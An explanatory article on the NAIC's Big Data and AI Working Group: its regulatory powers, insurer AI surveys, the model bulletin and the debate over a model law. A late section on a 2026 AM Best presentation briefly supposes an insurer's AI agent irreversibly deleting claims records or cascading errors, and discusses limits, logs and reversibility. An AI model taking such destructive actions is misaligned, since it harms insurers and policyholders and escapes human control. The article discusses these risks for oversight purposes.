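# The NAIC Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group

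## What the working group is and how it makes decisions

The Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group is a body of US state insurance regulators who study how insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) and prepare common ways of supervising it. It belongs to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories agree on shared standards. The "(H)" refers to its parent committee, the Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee, or H Committee. Officials from 39 states took part when the group met in Columbus, Ohio, in August 2026, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). The group's votes cannot make law.

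### State regulation and the NAIC's powers

The states do most of the insurance regulation in the United States. Each has its own insurance code and department, so an insurer that sells in thirty states answers to thirty regulators. The Supreme Court put this arrangement in doubt in 1944, when it held in the South-Eastern Underwriters case that insurance was interstate commerce. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which gives insurers a limited exemption from federal antitrust law to the extent that the states regulate them. The consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum presented this history to regulators in December 2019, in slides that quote an older NAIC white paper and are attached to NAIC's *Big Data (EX) Working Group* (2019). After the Act, every state passed laws on insurance rates. The NAIC had two model laws ready by 1946, and the states enacted versions that were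 similar but, after lobbying, not identical.

The NAIC is a Delaware non-profit corporation, according to its bylaws (NAIC, 2021). Its members write standards and best practices, review one another's work and coordinate oversight, according to its announcement of the H Committee (NAIC, 2021). The NAIC has no direct authority over insurers. In *NAIC regulators field complaints about transparency, closed meetings*, Hilton (2026) reported a sharp exchange over what that means in practice. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association called the NAIC "increasingly quasi-legislative". Anita Fox, Michigan's insurance director, replied that nothing it does "immediately becomes law in any state", because legislatures have to act first.

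Fox is right about statutes, but a regulator can issue a bulletin or send an insurer a questionnaire without legislative approval. The best-known NAIC documents on AI are of this kind.

### Model laws, model bulletins and examination aids

A model law is statutory text that binds insurers only in states that enact it. Since 2007, the NAIC has reserved model laws for subjects that need a national standard or uniformity among the states, and that it will commit significant staff time to. Before drafting one, a group needs permission from its parent committee and from the Executive Committee, which runs the NAIC. ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Changes Model Law Policy* (2007) reported that simple majorities are enough for this permission. The finished text needs a two-thirds vote of both the parent committee and the full membership. Commissioners who vote yes also commit to putting resources into getting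 the model adopted in their own states. The NAIC (2023) aims for adoption by a majority of states within three years.

Drafting is supposed to finish within a year plus one national meeting, but the deadline can be extended. The Executive Committee approved work on a new privacy model in August 2022. The minutes in NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2025) show that the H Committee was still granting extensions in December 2025, this time to the autumn of 2026.

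A bulletin is a regulator's notice to insurers about what existing law requires and what the department expects to see. A model bulletin is a template for one, such as the Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers, which the NAIC adopted in December 2023. The NAIC classes bulletins as guidelines, which are best practices that states may use. Guidelines do not require a two-thirds vote, and states are not expected to adopt them uniformly. A commissioner can issue a bulletin alone, but it cannot add a duty that the state's statutes do not support.

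An examination aid has even less formal force. It is a set of questions or procedures for the regulator's own staff, and the power to demand answers comes from the state's existing laws. One example is the working group's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until 2026. The draft in NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation* (2026) is labeled "Optional Supplemental Exhibits for State Regulators", and each state may change the questions or add its own. An insurer that receives the questions from its regulator may in practice have to answer them.

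### Two older groups

The working group has two predecessors. The older is the Big Data Working Group, and in 2016 the industry was already objecting to its proposed charges. A charge is a task a parent committee assigns to a group, normally for one year. Under Laura Cali, then Oregon's commissioner, the group wanted to recommend changes to the rules on insurers' use of consumer data, possibly including rules for data vendors. It also wanted a process for reviewing the complex models used in underwriting, pricing and claims, with the NAIC coordinating the reviews, and a list of the data and tools regulators would need to monitor the market.

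Harman (2016) reported in *Insurance Groups* that insurers' associations called all this too broad. Snyder, who then spoke for the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America, saw "no documented need for dramatic change" and warned of a costly new bureaucracy. Neil Alldredge of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) wanted a definition of big data first and thought regulators should look harder at the powers they already had. The ideas survived these objections. In 2025 another H Committee group was drafting a framework for outside vendors, and the Supplement is at least related to the coordinated model review.

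The group worked on the same questions for several years. A November 2017 draft, which Carrier Management (2018) summarized, covered whether regulators could see enough of insurers' models through rate filings and whether to prohibit some data variables. In October 2019, with Iowa commissioner Doug Ommen as chair, members questioned ISO Claims Solutions, which runs a shared claims database and scores claims for signs of fraud. Its representative conceded that the company had not measured how often the scoring wrongly flagged claims, or whether it affected low-income and minority consumers more than others.

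The working group concluded that regulators had adequate authority under existing law to review insurers' data and algorithms, including those supplied by vendors. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported this while the NAIC's separate AI group was still drafting its principles, so between September 2019 and June 2020. The members left open what to do about the vendors themselves. They discussed adopting rules similar to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports, and licensing vendors as advisory organizations, which compile loss data for insurers' pricing.

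This was roughly the position the associations had taken in 2016, and the Model Bulletin and the Supplement are both based on it. It concerns only the departments' legal power, not whether they have enough people to use it. In December 2025, Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff was still citing a lack of regulatory resources to explain a drafting choice.

The other predecessor, the Artificial Intelligence Working Group, was formed later and had a narrower job. It held its first call on September 5, 2019, with Jon Godfread of North Dakota as chair, according to Faegre Drinker's *NAIC Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2019). Its charge for 2020, set out in NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (EX) Working Group*, was to develop regulatory guidance, "beginning with guiding principles", by that summer's national meeting. The members adapted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation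 and Development to insurance.

The NAIC's Artificial Intelligence Working Group approved the AI principles on June 30, 2020, with 15 states in favor and one abstaining, according to Faegre Drinker's *NAIC's Artificial Intelligence Working Group Adopts Principles for AI* (2020). The NAIC adopted them on August 14. The principles call for accountability, compliance, transparency and safe, secure and robust outputs. Under the principles, insurers should also monitor their systems, remedy unintended harm and take active steps against proxy discrimination, in which a neutral-looking variable stands in for a protected trait such as race, according to Faegre Drinker's *NAIC Adopts Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The principles are not legally binding, and Godfread described them to the Business Record as "aspirational guideposts".

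Both groups reported to a task force of the Executive Committee. On December 16, 2021, NAIC members voted to create the H Committee, their first new lettered committee since 2004. By 2022, a single Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group reported to it.

### Charges and chairs

In 2022, the working group was still deciding what the problem was. Its charges were to research insurers' use of big data and AI, evaluate the existing frameworks for overseeing that use, review audit and certification programs, and assess what data and tools regulators lacked. *The Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group 2022 Workplan* (NAIC, 2022) divided this work into four workstreams: insurer surveys, outside vendors, monitoring tools, and ways to put the 2020 principles into effect. The fourth could still have led to a model regulation.

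The group's 2024 charges, which the H Committee approved on November 16, 2023, no longer included the review of audit programs. Work on vendors had moved to a separate task force. NAIC's *2024 Proposed Charges* (2023) directed the group to monitor state, federal and international activity on AI, educate regulators, and finish the work of an earlier forum on algorithmic bias. The forum's remaining work was to support adoption of the Model Bulletin, complete a glossary, and explore an artificial data set on which regulators could test predictive models for unfair discrimination.

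In November 2024, the H Committee adopted the 2025 charges and disbanded two other working groups to free resources for AI, Mondaq reported. Under those charges, the Big Data and AI group was to consider updating the regulatory framework. In May 2025, it asked the public whether the NAIC should pursue an AI model law.

NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* lists four charges for 2026. Research, monitoring and education remain, and AI systems evaluation is new. Under the new charge, the group is to identify or develop tools, training and guidance that help regulators review the AI that insurers use. This mostly formalized work already underway, since the group had spent the second half of 2025 editing its evaluation tool. NOLHGA's *NAIC Updates* (2025), a bulletin from the association of life and health guaranty funds, also lists support for the Model Bulletin as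 a change, but the group already had that task in 2024. The charges no longer include the artificial data set.

Elizabeth Kelleher Dwyer of Rhode Island, vice chair of the Big Data group in 2019, chaired the merged group in 2023, according to NAIC's *2023 Membership* (2023). Her co-vice chairs were the four people who had led the workstreams in 2022: Ommen, Amy Beard of Indiana, Adrienne Harris of New York and Kevin Gaffney of Vermont. Gaffney led the group's meetings in 2024 and was chairing the H Committee by that November. Michael Humphreys of Pennsylvania followed in 2025. Nathan Houdek of Wisconsin was presiding by February 2026, with Ommen and Mary Block of Vermont as co-vice chairs, posts they had also held under Humphreys.

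### From draft to adoption

A small group of regulators usually drafts a document with help from NAIC staff. The working group then "exposes" the draft, which means publishing it for comment for a stated period. The 2025 request for views on a model law was open for 45 days and drew 33 written responses from state departments, consumer representatives, health provider groups, trade associations, technology firms and consultants. Staff posted the letters on the group's website. Speakers from 15 organizations then presented their views at a public meeting that August, according to the NAIC (2025) minutes.

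Revision can take several rounds, and some of it happens in public. On November 5, 2025, the group circulated a second version of its evaluation tool, with a summary of the feedback and the regulators' responses. Two weeks later Humphreys asked for marked-up edits by December 2. The staff compiled these in a comment chart, and on December 7 the members went through it in an extended session in Hollywood, Florida, editing the document live on a screen. They worked by general consent, without formal motions. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) wanted to leave out algorithms that make no autonomous decisions, but the regulators refused because such algorithms still influence the people who decide. A group of annuity insurers proposed a new title for one exhibit, and the regulators accepted it immediately. The discussion ran so long that the members did not reach three of the four exhibits.

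After settling a text, the working group votes on it and sends it to the H Committee. The committee's scrutiny can be light. In December 2025, for example, it adopted the reports of five of its groups in one unanimous motion. Model laws must then go to the full membership, but the final step for other documents varies. In August 2026, the members voted on guidance for regulators about pharmacy benefit managers but only received the reports of the lettered committees, according to NAIC (2026). The Cybersecurity Working Group, by contrast, adopted a compliance guide at its own meeting in September 2025.

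The whole process can be quick, as it was for the 2020 principles. The parent task force exposed them the day after the AI group's vote, letters such as those in NAIC (2020) arrived by late July, and the NAIC adopted the text about six weeks after the first vote. The Supplement has taken much longer, with a 12-state pilot and two further exposures planned before a vote at the Fall National Meeting in November 2026.

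### Closed meetings and how to take part

NAIC working groups meet in public by default. The Policy Statement on Open Meetings, in the NAIC (2014) revision, has nine grounds for a closed, "regulator to regulator" session:

- litigation and legal advice
- pending investigations
- specific companies or individuals, including examinations
- the NAIC's internal administration
- election of its officers
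- consultations with NAIC staff on technical guidance
- accreditation reviews of state departments
- strategy on federal and international matters
- anything that a law, order or agreement makes confidential

When a meeting will be closed, the NAIC has to announce the reason in the meeting notice and again at the start of the meeting. A majority of the members present can also close an open meeting partway through. The open meetings policy doesn't cover roundtables or commissioners' conferences.

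For this group, the most important ground for closing a meeting is discussion of specific companies, which presumably covers the near-weekly meetings where the pilot states compared notes in 2026. The ground for staff consultations seems easier to apply beyond its intended purpose. The policy's examples are accounting manuals and financial-statement forms, but the Privacy Protections Working Group cited this ground twice in late 2025 for closed sessions on the next steps in drafting a model regulation.

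That lends some weight to complaints made at an Executive Committee hearing on March 24, 2026. Snyder described a growing perception that open meetings "tend to be confirmation of actions already discussed and agreed to". ThinkAdvisor (2026) quoted a letter in which NAMIC's Erica Weyhenmeyer described an "increased reliance" on closed sessions. Fox answered that the NAIC would be much less valuable to her without private discussion, because regulators get so little time together. The working group's own record gives some support to both sides. It edited its tool in front of the industry, but the drafting group had already chosen a single tool for both market conduct examinations (how an insurer treats consumers) and financial ones (its solvency and risk management), and the ACLI's objections in open session did not change the regulators' minds. Utah's commissioner, Jon Pike, said the review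 of the policy would continue. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the Executive Committee was still closing its own meetings under the policy's existing text.

Outsiders can follow most of the group's work from its web page, which lists staff contacts and the dates, purposes and Webex links of public meetings. Access to other sessions is less equal. Peter Gould, a retired annuity owner from Indiana, complained to the NAIC that fees and missing recordings favor paid lobbyists, and the Consumer Federation of America asked the NAIC to drop payment requirements in a letter included in NAIC (2026). Anyone can submit written comments during an exposure, and the H Committee also takes comments on the yearly charges.

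Comments that propose exact wording seem to have the most influence. When NAMIC's representative asked the group in December 2025 to define "support", "augment" and "automate", an Iowa regulator answered that the members were looking for suggested definitions. Someone who fails to persuade the NAIC can also take the argument to a state insurance department, since each state decides whether to issue a bulletin or use an examination aid, and in what form.

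## Finding out how insurers use AI: surveys and educational sessions

The working group's first task was research, and much of what it knows about insurers' AI comes from four surveys. Regulators surveyed private passenger auto insurers in 2021, home insurers in 2022, life insurers in 2023 and health insurers in the winter of 2024–25. They asked how insurers were using AI and whether they were managing the risks, and hoped to use the answers to design a way to supervise the industry. The group has also invited actuaries, health researchers and a rating agency to its meetings.

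### How a survey worked

States can order insurers to answer questions, which the NAIC cannot do. For the life survey, 14 states used their market conduct examination powers to do so, according to the NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. They sent the call letter on May 3, 2023, with answers due by June 30. A life insurer had to respond if it had at least $250 million in national life premiums in 2021, if it issued term insurance covering at least 10,000 lives that year, or if regulators had identified it as an "InsurTech" (technology-driven) company.

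The states defined AI as "models that can simulate learning in performing tasks". This included neural networks, image recognition and chatbots without scripted prompts, but not fixed scorecards, tables of risk points or recorded phone menus. The life and health surveys also counted generalized linear models (GLMs), while the auto and home surveys left them out. GLMs are long-used statistical models that relate predictive variables to an outcome, and they are common in insurance pricing.

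According to the NAIC minutes for March 2024, Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council asked whether the health survey would cover natural language processing and robotic process automation, in which software repeats scripted clerical steps. The final questionnaire, NAIC's *Health Insurance AI/ML Survey Questions Documentation* (2024), includes language processing but excludes systems that only follow preprogrammed rules, so the survey probably left out a good deal of ordinary automation.

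Each life insurer first told regulators whether it used AI, planned to use it or was exploring it. Companies that answered no to all three questions did not have to complete the rest of the survey. The others named the models they had for pricing and underwriting, marketing, and risk management, and reported the techniques in each model, who had built it and how close each use was to production. They also classified each model by whether it automated decisions without human intervention, augmented them by suggesting an answer to a person, or supported them by only providing information. Finally, they answered questions about governance and about what they told consumers regarding their data.

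Each company's answers are confidential, and the public sees only combined results. The states also agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company was complying with the law. These protections may have made insurers more candid, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the answers.

### What insurers reported

*Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results* (Gaffney, 2023) compares the first three surveys, and *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) adds the fourth.

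| Survey | Answers due | States | Main premium threshold | Companies answering | Use, plan to use or explore AI | GLMs counted as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | October 2021 | 9 | $75 million | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | December 2022 | 10 | $50 million | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | June 2023 | 14 | $250 million | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | January 2025 | 16 | $250 million | 93 | 92% | Yes |

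Each of these percentages includes insurers that planned to use AI or were exploring it, as well as those already using it. For life insurance, the states selected 179 companies, but 16 were exempted and two did not finish the survey, which left 161. Of those, 76 used AI, 8 planned to and 10 were exploring it, for a total of 94, or 58%. The 76 companies already using AI made up 47%.

The health survey has two headline figures for the same reason. Of its 93 companies, 78 (84%) used AI, 3 planned to and 5 were exploring it, so the wider share is 86 companies, or 92%. The press release, NAIC (2025), led with the 84%. That figure isn't comparable with the 58% for life insurers, which also counts companies that planned to use AI or were exploring it.

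The auto results are the oldest. Nine states sent the call letter on September 28, 2021, and gave companies a month to answer, according to NAIC's *Data Call* (2021). The report came out on December 8, 2022, according to law firm Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Fall 2022 National Meeting Highlights* (2022). Hilton's *NAIC survey* gave the 88% figure under a headline about insurers that "are using" AI, but the figure includes companies that were only planning or exploring. According to Gaffney, 52% of auto insurers' marketing models and 38% of their pricing and underwriting models automated decisions. Regulators also asked whether companies told consumers more about their data than the law requires. Fewer companies answered than expected, and almost all of them said no for most of their operations, according to Carlton Fields' *A Flurry of Algorithmic Activity at the NAIC 2022 Fall National Meeting*.

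Home insurers had until December 15, 2022, to respond, according to Mondaq's *US NAIC Spring 2023 National Meeting Highlights*. Their most common use of AI was for claims (54% of companies), followed by underwriting and marketing (47% each), fraud detection (42%), rating (35%) and loss prevention (14%), according to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2023). Companies with no interest in AI mostly saw no compelling business reason for it or were waiting for regulatory guidance.

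Life insurers used AI mainly to find customers and assess them. Marketing accounted for 36% of their models in production and underwriting for 34%. Twenty-nine companies already had AI in production that automatically approves or denies applications. Vendors had built more than half of the models for marketing and for pricing and underwriting. Governance was less developed. In pricing and underwriting, NAIC staff counted 47 of 94 companies that had adopted practices on accountability for their algorithms' compliance with the law. But 80 of 85 reported that their vendor contracts did not limit what they could disclose to regulators.

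The health survey is the most detailed. According to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 52 of the 93 responding companies had AI in production for strategic operations, which include contracting with doctors and hospitals. For utilization management (checking whether care is necessary and appropriate), 42 did, and for prior authorization, the approval that patients need before some treatments, 18 did. Humphreys gives these as 79%, 70% and 29%, but those percentages exclude companies with no plans to use AI for that operation. As shares of all respondents, the figures are 56%, 45% and 19%.

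Denials of care are the most sensitive use of AI. The staff wrote in the executive summary that 12% of companies use it to deny prior authorizations, which is misleading. In the detailed answers, 9 of the 76 companies selling individual major medical plans (12%) used, planned or were exploring AI to review requests for possible denial. Only four of them, about 5% of the 76, had it in production, and the other five were still at the research stage. AI that reviews requests for possible approval was much more common. 52 companies were interested in it, and 29 had it in production.

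Regulators also asked health insurers in detail about testing, which they had not done in the earlier surveys. Of 84 companies, 63 tested their algorithms' outcomes for bias and 59 audited their models, but only 32 used statistical methods to infer protected characteristics such as race. At least 31 companies therefore tested for bias without inferring these characteristics. An insurer must know or estimate race to compare outcomes by race. Some insurers have race data from clinical or administrative records, and others may have been testing for something else.

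Nearly 92% of health insurers reported governance principles modeled on the NAIC's, but fewer had adopted specific practices. For prior authorization, 61% had procedures for telling consumers about their data and letting them appeal. Most of the 78 insurers that used AI depended on vendors. Of these 78, 43 built systems internally with third-party components, 12 relied on third parties to develop them, and only 8 developed them entirely in-house.

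### Why the four lines are hard to rank

The difference over GLMs affects these comparisons because including them can only make an insurer more likely to count as an AI user. Life insurers came out lowest even with GLMs included, so their gap with auto and home insurers is probably real and may be larger than it looks. The four-point gap between auto and health insurers could easily come from the difference in definition alone.

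They could also come from the three years between the two surveys. InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* reported that Humphreys acknowledged this problem. Auto insurers answered more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and the deadline for home insurers was two weeks after its release, so neither survey shows much about generative AI. Even the health answers are nearly two years old at the end of 2026. Use of AI has almost certainly grown since then in all four lines.

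The companies surveyed also differ, because a $50 million threshold brings in smaller insurers than a $250 million one. Each company counts once, whatever its size, and companies in the same insurance group may answer separately. In the health report, one long answer about claims processing appears word for word three times, presumably because affiliates filed it.

### Doubtful answers and follow-up

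Insurers' associations anticipated some of the difficulties. In *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Draft Survey*, a comment letter on the auto questionnaire, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) supported the project but warned that companies would interpret the draft differently.

Some of the published results are odd. In the health survey, 22 companies reported AI in production for product pricing and plan design, yet Humphreys found none that had it in production for calculating rating factors. The first figure also covers plan design, which may explain part of the difference. In the life report's table of how long companies have been implementing AI, the figures for "less than one year" and "more than three years" are identical in all four operations. This looks like a copying error, but the staff concluded from the table that many models had been in place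 for three years or more.

Because the survey answers were self-reported, the regulators first tested the life and health questionnaires on a few companies and asked NAIC staff to look for inaccuracies in the data. In March 2024, Gaffney presented a plan to analyze the responses further with the NAIC's Center for Insurance Policy and Research. The group would also compare the responses with the Model Bulletin to see where the bulletin needed improvement or where regulators should follow up with the industry. By July, according to the NAIC minutes, the members were aligning the health questions with the bulletin.

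Regulators also arranged closed interviews with selected auto insurers. Shannen Logue of Pennsylvania said they would ask companies that had reported no AI whether they had since started using it. They would ask the others about generative AI, human involvement, vendors and model drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change). When asked by Birnbaum, the consumer advocate, Logue confirmed that the interviews would include companies whose auto and home answers were inconsistent. She expected the group to repeat the surveys every two to three years. Interviews are probably a better check than surveys because regulators can ask follow-up questions, but the public cannot see the answers.

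### Actuarial research on bias

A survey can show that an insurer tests for bias without showing whether the test works well. In March 2024, Dorothy Andrews, a behavioral data scientist and actuary on the NAIC's staff, presented research on bias from the American Academy of Actuaries and the Society of Actuaries to the group. Bias can enter through an unrepresentative sample, labels that record past outcomes unfairly, choices made in building the model, or the way a company applies it. Andrews discussed how hard each kind is to measure and stressed that the choice of fairness metrics and tests matters.

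She returned in July with the method that health insurers later cited most often for inferring race, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It combines three pieces of information:

P(race | surname, first name, location) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(location | race)

The calculation starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname. It then adjusts for how common the first name and the location are within each racial group, and rescales the results so they add up to one. The formula assumes that first names, surnames and locations are independent within each group, which is only roughly true.

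Andrews showed that BIFSG got her own race wrong. The method is meant for large groups rather than individuals, but she also cited a study of taxation in which it predicted higher audit rates for white taxpayers than for others, contrary to the actual rates. Birnbaum replied that "perfect is the enemy of good" and saw no reason for the NAIC not to endorse BIFSG for testing racial bias. His argument is strongest where the alternative is no test. But an error that differs by race can hide the disparity an insurer is looking for, so a BIFSG test that finds no disparity is weak evidence that none exists.

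### AI in health coverage decisions

In November 2024, while health insurers were still filling in their questionnaires, the group heard from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. NORC and the NAIC's consumer representatives had studied the use of AI in utilization management. NORC's report, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance* (2024), draws on a review of 113 publications and the views of a health plan executive, a regulator, physicians' representatives, consumer advocates and others.

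NORC distinguished three kinds of AI: AI that only does administrative work, such as scanning large data sets; AI that decides cases using fixed inputs; and AI that changes its own algorithm as it learns from data. Insurers hoped for faster approvals and less clerical work. Critics worried about biased training data and badly chosen incentives, and one consumer advocate pointed to "a gap in the patients who are able to fight back" against denials. NORC recommended disclosure to regulators and consumers, audits by specialists, accessible appeals, and clinical reviewers with the authority to overrule the AI.

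The study interviewed only one health plan executive, so it could not establish how common these practices were. The health survey provided some of those figures. Several insurers wrote in the survey that people make every decision to deny care. NORC's point about authority still applies to these insurers, because a reviewer who is short of time or afraid to disagree with the system may approve whatever it suggests.

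### Predictive, generative and agentic AI

The group held panels on AI governance in June and July 2026. On August 13, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, offered it a way of sorting the newer systems. The NAIC minutes record his three working terms:

- Predictive AI scores, ranks, classifies or flags something, as in pricing or sorting claims. The familiar questions are whether the insurer has tested the model, whether it is fair and whether its performance is changing.
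- Generative AI creates content, such as a summary of a claim file, and can sound confident when it is wrong. An insurer also has to protect sensitive information and test the system again when a vendor updates the model.
- Agentic AI works through a series of steps toward a goal and can use tools or change records along the way. One error can set off others before a person steps in, so the insurer needs to limit the system's permissions, log its actions and be able to stop or reverse them.

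To judge how risky a system is, Imsirovic would consider not just these labels but also the importance of the decision, the system's autonomy, how quickly it can change, whether the company can explain its results, and how much the insurer depends on a vendor. An agent that makes narrowly defined policy changes may need less oversight than one that pays claims.

He also argued that approving a model is not the same as approving its deployment. When the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated cyberattacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by 59% without retraining. An insurer could therefore increase its risk without changing the model, by giving it more time, better tools or wider permissions.

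The regulators asked mostly practical questions. Block compared overseeing an agent to supervising a "nonhuman employee" and thought insurers should plan for its failure as they would for the loss of a key staff member. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada said a person can correct a chatbot's misleading answer to a customer, but an agent could irreversibly delete the company's claims records. Imsirovic worried most that companies new to the technology might adopt it without thinking through such problems. He added that agentic AI was still mostly in early pilots, typically in lower-stakes roles such as answering common questions.

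Joshua Hershman of Connecticut asked how regulators should distinguish between levels of governance. Imsirovic recommended looking for a pattern of evidence, including a useful inventory of AI systems, monitoring that leads to action and cases in which a human reviewer changed the outcome. Ommen asked whether insurers were putting their procedures in writing. AM Best has no official process for collecting this information, so Imsirovic based his answer on his conversations with companies. They most consistently told him that a human was in the loop, but he had not seen much documentation.

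## From findings to rules: the Model Bulletin, a possible model law and outside vendors

The documentation that Imsirovic found scarce is the core of the NAIC's main guidance on AI. Under the Model Bulletin, which the NAIC adopted on December 4, 2023, an insurer should have a written program governing its use of AI systems. The working group did some of the preparatory work, but the H Committee wrote the bulletin.

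The committee published two drafts for comment during 2023 before sending the Bulletin to the full membership. The working group contributed its early work on the 2020 principles and, presumably, what it had learned from the auto and home surveys. After the Bulletin was adopted, the working group's job was to encourage states to issue it.

### What an insurer should have in place

The Bulletin rests on existing state laws, and each state inserts its own. Wisconsin's version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, 2025), cites the state's rules on unfair marketing practices and on settling claims. Insurers have to obey these rules whatever method they use to reach a decision, so a claim denial that would be illegal if an adjuster made it is also illegal if a model produced it.

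To avoid such violations, the insurer should write and maintain an "AIS Program", the Bulletin's name for an insurer's controls on AI systems. Senior managers run the program and answer to the board for it. It covers the insurer's whole business, from product design and marketing to claims and fraud detection, and each AI system from design to retirement. The insurer decides who can approve a system, how staff report problems and how it will notify consumers that it is using AI.

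The risk controls are more technical. An insurer should keep an inventory of its predictive models, record each model's purpose, and check where the data came from and whether it suits that purpose. It should also test the models, retest them when necessary and watch for drift. Before using outside data or models, it should investigate the vendor and, where possible, negotiate a contract that allows audits and requires the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries.

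Finally, the insurer should be ready to show all this to a regulator. When the Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) announced its version, it said the text lists the information and documents the department may request in market conduct investigations and examinations.

How much of this a company needs depends on its own assessment of the risk to consumers. The assessment covers the kind of decision, the possible harm, how much humans are involved and how much the company relies on vendors. An insurer can also show by other means that it complies with the law. This flexibility is reasonable for a small company that uses one purchased fraud score. But it lets each insurer rate the risk of its own systems, so two companies with the same model could end up with very different controls. A regulator would probably not notice the difference without examining both companies.

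### The missing definition of "bias"

The drafters deliberately left "bias" and "harm" without formal definitions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. They focused the Bulletin instead on "adverse consumer outcomes", meaning decisions that hurt a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. The Bulletin does define the degree of potential harm, as the severity of the economic effect an adverse consumer outcome has on the consumer. Both definitions therefore depend on existing law.

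The choice matters because people use "bias" to mean different things. A statistician means a systematic error in an estimate, while a consumer advocate often means worse results for a protected group, whatever the cause. The concept in insurance law, unfair discrimination, is narrower and usually means treating people differently when their expected costs are alike.

An auto insurer's model might use a trait that accurately predicts claims but is more common in one racial group. The model's estimates could be free of statistical error, and the prices could be lawful in many states, even though members of that group pay more on average. An advocate may call that bias and the insurer may call it accurate pricing, and the Bulletin does not settle the disagreement.

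The Bulletin probably could not have banned unequal results more broadly, because many states' statutes gave no basis for such a ban. The drawback is that insurers and regulators can mean different tests when they talk about testing for bias. The Bulletin gave the health insurers that reported such tests no common definition.

### Adoption by the states

By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the Bulletin, according to a status list in NAIC (2026). Alaska was first, on February 1, 2024, and 21 of the 25 jurisdictions acted that year. Four followed in 2025, ending with Hawaii in December, and none did in the first four months of 2026. The list also includes California, Colorado, New York and Texas, which have their own regulation or guidance.

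That leaves 22 states in neither category. They include two whose commissioners have led NAIC work on AI. Florida's commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, chairs the H Committee, and North Dakota's chaired the group that wrote the 2020 principles.

The count is also a loose measure of uniformity. The NAIC warns that it has not determined whether each state's text contains every element of the model. The difference between adopting and non-adopting states is probably smaller than it looks on the map, because an insurer in a state without the Bulletin still has to obey that state's laws on unfair trade practices, and a national company will probably write one AIS Program for everywhere it sells.

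### The debate over a model law

In May 2025, the working group asked whether the NAIC should go further and write a model law on AI. Law firm Mayer Brown dates the request to May 12, while the NAIC's H Committee minutes give May 15. The group described governance, transparency and accountability as the likely pillars of such a law. It also asked whether the law should apply to all lines of insurance or one at a time, whether it should cover vendors' systems, and how it should treat small companies.

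The hearing took place in Minneapolis on August 12. Mayer Brown reported that supporters wanted uniform rules across the states, stronger consumer protection and a scope that included vendors. Their best argument is that, without a statute, an insurer does not break the law merely by having a poor AIS Program.

The consumer representatives wanted a law to set a minimum standard and to make insurers' use of AI more visible. They also asked for a fourth pillar on consumer protection. Governance and accountability mostly concern how a company manages itself, so an insurer could have excellent committees and records while its customers still had no right to an explanation or a correction.

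Many other speakers thought a model law was premature. They wanted regulators and the industry to identify a problem before writing a law to solve it. Insurers, trade associations and technology firms pointed to laws, such as those on unfair trade practices, that already apply to decisions made with AI. Some speakers added that a statute would be hard to "future-proof" and that regulators could revise guidance more easily.

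The working group's experience gives this last objection some weight. Regulators changed their minds between surveys about whether to count GLMs as AI, and they needed only a new questionnaire to make the change. Dozens of legislatures could need years to make the same change in their insurance codes. The claim that existing law is sufficient is less convincing. It may be sufficient for insurers, but regulators have little direct power over the vendors that build many of the models.

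Several speakers urged the group to concentrate on its evaluation tool, now the Supplement, and that is roughly what it did. The members planned to return to the model law at a later meeting, but their 2026 charges do not include drafting one. The group's August 2026 report to the H Committee, in the NAIC minutes, discusses the Supplement and the AM Best presentation but does not mention a model law. The proposal seems to be on hold. It could return if examinations uncover harm that current law does not cover, which is the evidence opponents asked for.

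### From a task force to a vendor framework

The Bulletin reaches vendors only through insurers because insurance departments generally have no authority over a company that just sells data or software. In August 2026, Wes Bissett of the Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America suggested that the NAIC's privacy group regulate service providers directly. Dwyer, who chairs that group, asked how it could do so without authority over them. Bissett replied that legislatures could give enforcement powers to insurance departments or attorneys general.

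Regulators can rely on insurers for information about vendors' models only if insurers can get it. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania, where companies submit about 7,000 property and casualty rate filings, said insurers do not have access to vendors' data sets and model details. A clause in an insurer's contract with a vendor is little help to a regulator if the insurer has never seen those details.

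The NAIC gave the problem to a separate task force for 2024. By August 2025, it was meeting as the Third-Party Data and Models Working Group, which, like the Big Data and AI group, reports to the H Committee (minutes in NAIC 2025). Jason Lapham of Colorado chairs it. According to the NAIC, the members adopted definitions of data and model vendors that September. They released a first draft framework for public comment on December 9.

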